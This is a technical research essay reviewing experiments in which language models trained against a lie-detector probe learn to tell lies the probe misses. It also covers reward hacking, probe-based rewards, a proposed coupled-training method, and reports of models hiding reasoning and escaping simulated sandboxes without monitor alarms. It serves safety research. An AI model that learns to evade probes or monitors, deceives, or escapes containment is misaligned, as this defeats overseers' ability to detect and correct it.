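The reference models train only on the chosen answers, so they can be used to check the effect of imitation alone. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the reference models' lie rate barely changed as the detector's true positive rate fell, although the labels favoured lies more often. The models may not have learned this pattern because they made only one pass through the noisy data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment at a true positive rate of 70%, their 8-billion-parameter reference model lied in 39% of its answers, compared with 30% of the chosen answers. Imitation therefore didn't exactly reproduce the labels' average error, but neither study's reference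 models came close to the 85% lie rate seen with GRPO.

DPO's results were also much closer to imitation. DPO in theory has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, but it trains on one fixed pair of answers per question and gets no feedback on new answers. This makes it harder to learn what distinguishes the lies the probe misses from those it flags. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO policies may be largely unable to tailor their answers to the probe. Their evidence covers only this dataset, and a larger or more varied set of pairs might give DPO enough information to do so.

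### What keeps the policy honest

A better probe misses fewer lies but doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because each missed lie still gets a reward of 2, while the truth gets 1. With unlimited data and training, a policy that only maximised reward would lie wherever it could find a lie that the probe misses. Honesty at high true positive rates must therefore come from the penalty or from training's failure to find those lies.

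GRPO reduces the reward by β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of lies from 95% to 25% when the lie detector's true positive rate was about 68%. At a rate of about 91%, β had much less effect on the GRPO policies, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

The standard solution for this kind of objective helps to explain these results. At the optimum,

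```
odds of a missed lie        odds in the
against the truth      =    reference model    ×   exp(reward advantage / β)
```

A lie that the detector misses has an advantage of 1 over the truth, so training to the optimum would multiply its odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at the paper's default of β = 0.1.

Suppose the reference model lies in 22% of its answers, as the original model did, and the probe misses 32% of these lies, so that missed lies make up 7% of the model's answers. With a perfect reward model, the optimal policy would lie about 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1. The observed rate at β = 0.5 was lower, at 25%, as we would expect if the reward model had learned only part of the advantage of missed lies.

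The same calculation shows that the default penalty can't explain honesty at high true positive rates. If the probe misses only 9% of lies, missed lies make up 2% of the reference model's answers. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would still lie almost every time, but the trained policies were mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the reward model having too few examples to learn which lies the probe misses. Of the 58,500 lies in the preference data, the probe misses about 18,700 at a true positive rate of 68%, but only about 5,300 at 91%. The policy may also produce too few missed lies during training to learn that they are rewarded.

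To test the role of the reward model, Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger one directly on the three rewards, so its training data showed which lies the probe had missed. With this model, the policy became honest only when the probe's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. At a given true positive rate, the stronger reward model generally led to more lying.

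The policy's behaviour changed much more sharply than the reward model did. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lie rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone could explain the increase in lying.

The odds formula may explain how a small change could have had a large effect. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a kind of lie by 20 if the reward model scores it 0.3 above the truth, and divides them by 20 if the score is 0.3 below. This explanation is an inference that the experiments did not test separately.

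### Larger models

A larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses, so a true positive rate that is safe for a small model could be unsafe for a large one. But probes also tend to be more accurate on larger models. In Cundy and Gleave's tests, the AUROC rose from 0.981 with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 with 70 billion.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a method similar to GRPO and adjusted the penalty for diverging from the reference model during training, so that all the policies ended up about equally far from their reference models. When the lie detector's true positive rate was 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest.

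Larger reward models did favour missed lies more strongly when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or less, but larger reference models lied less, which compensated. Across the experiments, a policy's rate of undetected lies was associated about equally with the reference model's rate and with the reward model's preference for missed lies. This is a correlation, but it fits the odds formula, which includes both quantities.

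Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that deception rose more gradually as the true positive rate fell, so a sudden switch to almost constant lying is not inevitable. At 70%, their 8-billion-parameter policy lied in 57.5% of its answers, according to the 2025 judge prompt. They suggest that the rise was more gradual mainly because of how they controlled the penalty and because they trained the reward model for less time.

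The measured lie rate also depends on the judge prompt. With a stricter prompt, the same policy's lie rate was 74%. A human who reviewed the 33 answers on which the two prompts disagreed, without knowing either verdict, agreed with the stricter prompt on 28. The earlier study's lie rates for deceptive policies may therefore be too low.

### When the labels copy the probe's mistakes

Both studies also tested a version of the protocol in which no expert reviews the flagged answers, and each one gets a reward of −1 whether or not it is truthful. Skipping this review would save 48,600 expert judgments in a dataset of 120,000 answers, half of them lies, at a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. But it also puts the probe's false positives directly into the labels.

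Cundy and Gleave found that the cheaper version gave similar results at most true positive rates, except that one policy lied much more at 95%. They suggest that the false alarms may have given the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase, even with a probe that flagged about half of truthful answers because it had been trained on a different dataset.

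The rewards show why a high false-alarm rate might do little damage. Suppose each pair contains one lie and one truthful answer, and the probe flags 99% of lies and half of truthful answers, with unrelated errors on the two. If it flags both answers, each has an even chance of being chosen. If it flags only the lie, the truthful answer has an 88% chance. Overall, the labels favour the truthful answer about 69% of the time, so a reward model can still learn to rank truth above lies. However, if the false alarms were concentrated on one kind of truthful answer, the policy could learn to avoid that kind.

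An overall true positive rate can also hide a kind of lie that the probe almost always misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected truthful and deceptive answers from models. Most of the deceptive answers followed an instruction to deceive, but some did not. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model.

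Uninstructed lies made up only about 9% of the smaller model's deceptive answers, so they barely affected the probe's overall accuracy. Under the three rewards, though, they would earn an average of 2 − 3(0.09) = 1.73, compared with 1 for telling the truth. A policy could therefore earn more by telling such lies at random, without searching for ones the probe misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that many of these answers were only subtly misleading, so the low detection rate isn't strong evidence that the probe is broken. The low rate does mean that a developer should measure the true positive rate separately on uninstructed lies.

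### How far the results extend

The follow-up covers much larger models, but it still trains the policies on DolusChat with simulated reviewers. Every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a lie, whereas real preference data also contains pairs of honest answers that differ in quality. The follow-up didn't test DPO, which trains on fixed pairs, so the evidence that this kind of training is safer comes only from the earlier study.

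Cundy and Gleave trained and tested their probe on the same kind of data, which favours the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a probe fitted to answers written by other models could flag more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. The probe in Cundy and Gleave's main experiments also read the original model's activations instead of the policy's, so a policy could evade it only by changing its text.

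Neither study compares these policies with one trained on the trusted labels alone. The GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its answers was clearly worse than the original model, but we can't tell whether the probe helped the more honest policies beyond what the trusted labels on 5% of conversations would have done. Cundy and Gleave argue that cheap reviewers are still useful for judging the quality of honest answers, but their dataset doesn't measure that quality.

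### Optimising against a probe without evasion

Optimising against a probe doesn't always lead to evasion. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores directly as rewards to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model. They trained the probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search. When a probe flagged a likely false claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

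The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, as judged by Gemini. Most of this reduction came from using the probes after training to find false claims and choose the best of 32 responses. The policy's own improvement accounted for 10 percentage points, which is the relevant figure for a training-only signal. The policy made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

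Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier to learn than evasion. They attribute this to the frozen copy and to additional rewards for readable, relevant answers, but warn that further optimisation might change the outcome.

The rewards may also explain part of the difference from the lie-detector experiments. If a missed lie earns U, the truth earns T and a flagged lie earns D, lying pays when the probe flags less than this share of the policy's lies:

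```
(U − T) / (U − D)
```

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the limit is one third. If reviewers preferred missed lies only slightly, with U = 1.1, the limit would fall to about 5%. If U equals T, lying never earns more than telling the truth.

Prasad and colleagues' method is closer to this last case, because it rewards a false correction no more than a true one with the same probe score. This comparison is an inference, since neither team varied how much more an undetected error earned than a correct answer. Even with equal rewards, a policy could learn to produce false corrections if they were easier to find than true ones.

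## What joint training would require of probes and monitors

In the lie-detector experiments, the probe and the reviewers produced the labels, and nothing corrected those labels before the reward model learned from them. Coupled training would add a correction by fitting the teacher to trusted labels and to the student. No study described here, including that of Shi and colleagues, tried coupled training on a safety probe, so what follows is a proposal.

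### One round of training

As in the opening example, X is the text, W is the probe's score, and Y is an expert's verdict on whether the answer is deceptive. Here the student f is a reward model.

```
PREPARE
  freeze a copy of the chat model, and a probe fitted on other data
  collect 10,200 answers and record the probe's score W for each
  draw 200 of them at random and ask experts for verdicts Y
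  fit a first teacher g on those 200

ONE ROUND, at a given λ
  1. g scores the 10,000 unreviewed answers from text and W
  2. refit f on text alone, to match the 200 verdicts and g's 10,000 scores
  3. f scores the 10,000 unreviewed answers
  4. refit g on text and W, to match f's scores (weight 1 each)
     and the 200 verdicts (weight λ each)

FINISH
  repeat until f and g settle, for each candidate λ
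  keep the λ whose f best predicts held-out verdicts
  discard g and the probe, and use f as the reward model
```

For plain answers in the earlier example, the refit at λ = 50 moves a correct teacher's scores from 82% to 51% for flagged answers and from 2.6% to 11% for unflagged ones. The average across all plain answers is still 20%, so the next round doesn't change the student. If the teacher's average had been wrong, the verdicts would have corrected it over several rounds.

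Choosing λ requires repeating the joint training for each candidate value. On the Parkinson's data, Shi and colleagues tried 41 values with five-fold cross-validation and up to 15 rounds each, for a maximum of 3,075 rounds. That is practical for random forests but not for a large reward model. A developer could instead fit f and g as linear models on fixed text features from a small language model, and solve for both with one system of equations. The weights would need a penalty, because λ would have almost no effect if the student fit all 200 verdicts exactly.

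### Verdicts that are right where the probe is wrong

Coupled training treats the trusted labels as correct, so it can't remove a mistake that the experts share with the probe. In the earlier case where the experts missed the same hedged lies as the probe, the student would learn a rate of 12% instead of 20% at every λ. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the error, because the held-out labels contain it too.

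Such overlap can arise easily, because probes often learn from the same kind of judge that later supplies the verdicts. In an experiment on false claims, Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to evaluate the trained model, with the same prompts and tools. They acknowledge that this makes most labels consistent by construction, and they audited some of the judgments by hand. A developer who took trusted labels from such a judge would give W and Y the same blind spots.

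Even when the verdicts are correct, there can be too few of them on the answers that matter. Of 200 random answers in the example, about 100 are hedged, the probe leaves 84 of those unflagged, and about eight of the 84 are deceptive. The teacher has only those eight cases from which to learn how often the probe misses a hedged lie. The true rate of deception among unflagged hedged answers is 9.5%, but an estimate from 84 verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

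### Rare harms

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 verdicts contains 0.2 harmful answers on average, and 82% of such samples contain none. A developer would need about 23,000 verdicts to get 23 harmful answers, the number of positive examples in the bank experiment.

Cross-validation can't choose λ without harmful examples, because when every verdict is "safe", the student that scores every answer as safe looks best. The teacher may also learn to ignore a good probe. A probe with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about two of the 200 answers, and usually both would be false alarms. The teacher would learn that flags are uninformative, even though 8.7% of flagged answers are harmful, 87 times the rate among all answers.

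A sample with only one harmful answer doesn't help much either. Cross-validation puts that answer in either the training part or the held-out part, so no student that has learned from a harmful answer is tested on another. That test needs at least two harmful answers, which fewer than 2% of samples contain.

The developer could instead ask for verdicts on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. About nine of the flagged answers would be harmful, enough to show that flags help identify harmful answers. Because this sample over-represents flagged answers, each verdict on an unflagged answer would have to count 90 times as much as each verdict on a flagged one. Without those weights, the share of harmful answers would appear to be about 4%, rather than 0.1%.

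The developer would learn almost nothing from this sample about the harmful answers that the probe misses. Only about one unflagged answer in 20,000 is harmful, so finding one would take about 20,000 verdicts on randomly chosen answers, on average. Writing harmful answers on purpose takes less work, but a probe may catch those far more often than natural ones, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with instructed lies.

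Coupled training is better suited to common failures, which may include reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing the task as intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. At those rates, 200 verdicts would cover at least 100 hacks and, at the highest rate, only about eight honest attempts. Goodfire's probes caught hacks that monitors reading the models' written reasoning missed. The company is still researching how to use the probes to prevent hacking during training.

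### Labelled and unlabelled answers from one source

Coupled training also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. A developer could break this assumption just by fitting the probe to the same 200 verdicts that the teacher uses. A linear probe that reads thousands of activations can fit 200 verdicts perfectly. W would then match Y on those answers, so the teacher would learn to rely on the probe completely. The probe would still make its usual mistakes on the other 10,000 answers, and the teacher would pass them on.

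The probe therefore needs its own labels, or the developer must score each labelled answer with a version of the probe that didn't train on it. A separate set of labels may not need to be large. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a linear probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B, using the probe to grade science answers for a reward. The probe's macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, was 0.767 after training on 50 questions, 0.805 after 100 and 0.834 after 1,000. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score at 1,000 questions to at most 0.840. Detecting deception may take more labels than grading science answers.

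The distribution shifts again when f is used as a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the chat model moves towards answers that f scores highly, including those it overrates. These answers may be unlike the 10,200 in f's training data. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* similarly argues that a filter for bad behaviour has to be more reliable when used during reinforcement learning than when it only selects data for distillation, because reinforcement learning optimises against it. Even in distillation, bad examples that are too subtle for the filter can affect the student.

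Fitting f to a fixed set of answers is like distillation in this respect, but training a chat model on f's scores is not. As the chat model changed, a developer would have to keep collecting new answers and verdicts and refitting f and g on them.

### When the signal depends on the model

The assumption that fits probes worst is that W stays fixed, because a probe's score depends on the weights θ of the model it reads:

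```
W  =  probe( activations of the model with weights θ, given the text X )
```

The coupled objective rewards agreement between g(X, W) and f(X). When θ is fixed, training can improve agreement only by changing f or g. If the developer builds f on the same model that the probe reads, training also changes θ, and W can drift towards f's predictions.

At the extreme, the probe's score would equal the expert's verdict on every reviewed answer and the student's prediction on every other. A teacher that repeated the score would then fit the verdicts and agree with the student perfectly at any λ. The training objective would look excellent, but the student would have learned nothing from W beyond the 200 verdicts. This follows from the objective, and no experiment described here has tested it.

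A developer can reduce the problem by treating W as a constant in each update, as the object-tracking method described earlier does with its reliability weights. Training then doesn't directly optimize W, but updates to the shared weights still shift the activations as a side effect.

How much W can move depends on which model the probe reads and on whether the developer retrains it.

| Arrangement | What can change W | Main drawback |
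|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on a frozen copy | Only the text | The copy may not represent behaviour that the chat model learns later |
| Frozen probe on the live model | The text and the model's weights | A falling score is ambiguous |
| Retrained probe on the live model | The text, the weights and the probe | Each retraining needs new verdicts |

The frozen copy matches the theory most closely. The chat model can lower its score only by writing something different, so W remains a fixed function of the text. This requires keeping a second model in memory during training.

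With a frozen probe on the live model, a lower score could mean that the answers have improved or that the activations have moved away from what the probe learned to read. A developer who has kept the old model can separate the two effects:

```
change in average score

  =  [ old model on new answers  −  old model on old answers ]    text changed
  +  [ new model on new answers  −  old model on new answers ]    activations changed
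```

Suppose the probe's average score falls from 0.30 to 0.10, but the new answers score 0.25 when the probe reads the old model's activations on them. The new text would then explain 0.05 of the fall and changed activations 0.15, so most of the apparent improvement wouldn't come from the answers themselves. Even the 0.05 drop wouldn't prove honesty, because the new text may contain lies that the probe misses.

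Prasad and colleagues ran a check much like the second line. During training, their reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model. Afterwards, they used the probes to pick the best of 32 proposed corrections, once with the copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, so training had not noticeably disturbed what the probes measured. The check used one training run, and it can't show what would have happened if the probes had read the live model from the start.

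Retraining the probe lets it track changes in the model, but it also changes what a score means. After each retraining, the developer would have to rescore all 10,000 unreviewed answers and refit the teacher. If each retraining took 100 new verdicts, ten retrainings would use 1,000, five times as many as the proposal's trusted set contains.

### Probe scores as rewards and penalties

Some researchers skip the text-only student and put the probe's score directly into the reward. Optimising a model against a monitor can degrade the monitor, so these experiments need a check that was not used in training.

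Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with probes and would have cost about $344,064 with Gemini and web search. The trained model's scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the reduction in false claims came without an obvious loss of quality.

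The evidence on detection is less complete. After training, the probes that look for false claims flagged 61% of them when the model's corrections stayed out of the text, and 88% of their flags were correct. Prasad and colleagues don't give the original model's figures at the same threshold, so we can't tell whether training made the remaining false claims harder to find. They could have tested this directly with a detector trained on labels from another source.

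Other work uses the score as a penalty. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract it from the reward:

```
new reward  =  original reward  −  c × (score for the unwanted trait)
```

The developer sets the strength c. To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the penalty with three alternatives: steering the model's activations, removing the affected tokens, and adding a training prompt that asks for the trait so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. All four could substantially reduce the number of answers that a judge found to express the trait. Removing tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole answer.

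In this test, the team knew which trait it had planted and could build clean examples of it. A deception probe with systematic false alarms would be a harder case. If it scored honest hedged answers 0.3 higher than honest plain ones, a penalty with c = 1 would reduce the reward for every honest hedged answer by an extra 0.3. The formula would not correct this, but a coupled teacher could learn from trusted labels that a high score is weaker evidence of deception in hedged answers.

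Cundy and Gleave cite another positive result. Papadatos and Freedman added a linear probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to a method that picks the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell. These studies show that a probe's score can improve a model's behaviour, but none of them compares a direct reward with a teacher fitted to trusted labels.

### Where signal quality is heading

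The teacher in coupled training uses verdicts on one model's answers to learn how much weight to give W. If the signal is less reliable on the next model, those verdicts become misleading. Suppose a probe's true positive rate on plain answers falls from 90% to 60%, while the teacher keeps its old scores of 82% and 2.6%. A student that learned the teacher's average would estimate the deception rate at about 15% instead of 20%.

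The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening in these tests, some faster than the institute expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that, without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

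In another test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

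OpenAI expects the same trend. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase the model's control over what it writes. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability.

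These results concern monitors that read reasoning or actions, so they don't show whether activation probes are getting worse. Goodfire found that probes catch hacks that reasoning monitors miss, which is a reason to hope that probes will stay accurate for longer. A developer who uses either kind of signal would still need to remeasure its error rates on each new model, using new verdicts.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

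A direct test could use DolusChat, the dataset from the lie-detector studies, because its background facts settle which answers are deceptive. The researcher would take one answer from each conversation so that 20% are deceptive, make half of the answers hedged, and give the teacher a flag as W. With the true labels known, the researcher can start from perfect flags and add errors of a chosen kind to 10,000 unlabelled answers:

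- **Random errors:** remove the flag from 200 lies and add one to 200 honest answers, split evenly between plain and hedged. The probe still flags 20% of each kind.
- **Systematic errors:** remove the flag from 400 of the 1,000 hedged lies. The probe flags 20% of plain answers but only 12% of hedged ones.
- **Shared errors:** make the same systematic errors, and mark the missed lies as honest in the trusted labels too.

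Each condition has 400 wrong flags, so only their pattern differs. The 200 labelled answers would get errors at the same rates. Four students would then learn from the same data.

| Arm | What cross-validation chooses |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | The student's penalty |
| Two-stage | The teacher's and student's penalties |
| Two-stage with a tunable teacher weight | The penalties, and a weight on the pseudo-labels from 0 to 1 |
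| Coupled | The penalties and λ |

The third arm matters most because it is the fairer version of two-stage training proposed earlier. If coupled training beats ordinary two-stage training but not the third arm, the gain came from weakening the signal, and the developer doesn't need to refit the teacher.

Simple arithmetic gives the expected results for systematic errors. A student trained on the trusted labels alone would typically misjudge the rate of deception among hedged answers by 4 percentage points, because its estimate would rest on about 100 verdicts. A two-stage teacher that could distinguish hedged answers from plain ones would reduce this error to about 3 points. A teacher that could not distinguish them would lead its student to estimate the rate at 24% for plain answers and 16% for hedged ones, although the true rate is 20% for both. The gap between the student's two estimates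 on new answers is therefore a good main measure, alongside the Brier score. In the condition with shared errors, all four arms should fail, and success in any arm would suggest that the true labels had leaked into training.

DolusChat is large enough to repeat this with 100 separate sets of 200 trusted labels. Coupled training would have to beat the tunable two-stage arm in at least 61 of the 100 comparisons to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researcher should also repeat the coupled arm with W shuffled, as a placebo.

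In a second stage, the researcher would use the students as reward models, training a separate chat model on the scores of each: the coupled student, the tunable two-stage student and the labelled-only student. Neither lie-detector study included the labelled-only student as a baseline. For the coupled student, the researcher would do a separate run for each of the three probe arrangements, refitting f and g on new answers as the chat model changed. Only these runs could show whether agreement improves because the student learns or because W changes.

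The final judge should have the background facts and must not have supplied labels for the probe, the teacher or the choice of λ. A second detector, fitted on different data and kept out of training, would show whether lies had become harder to find in general or only for the original probe. People should also check a random sample of answers that neither detector flags, since the experiment would otherwise count a lie that both miss as an honest answer.
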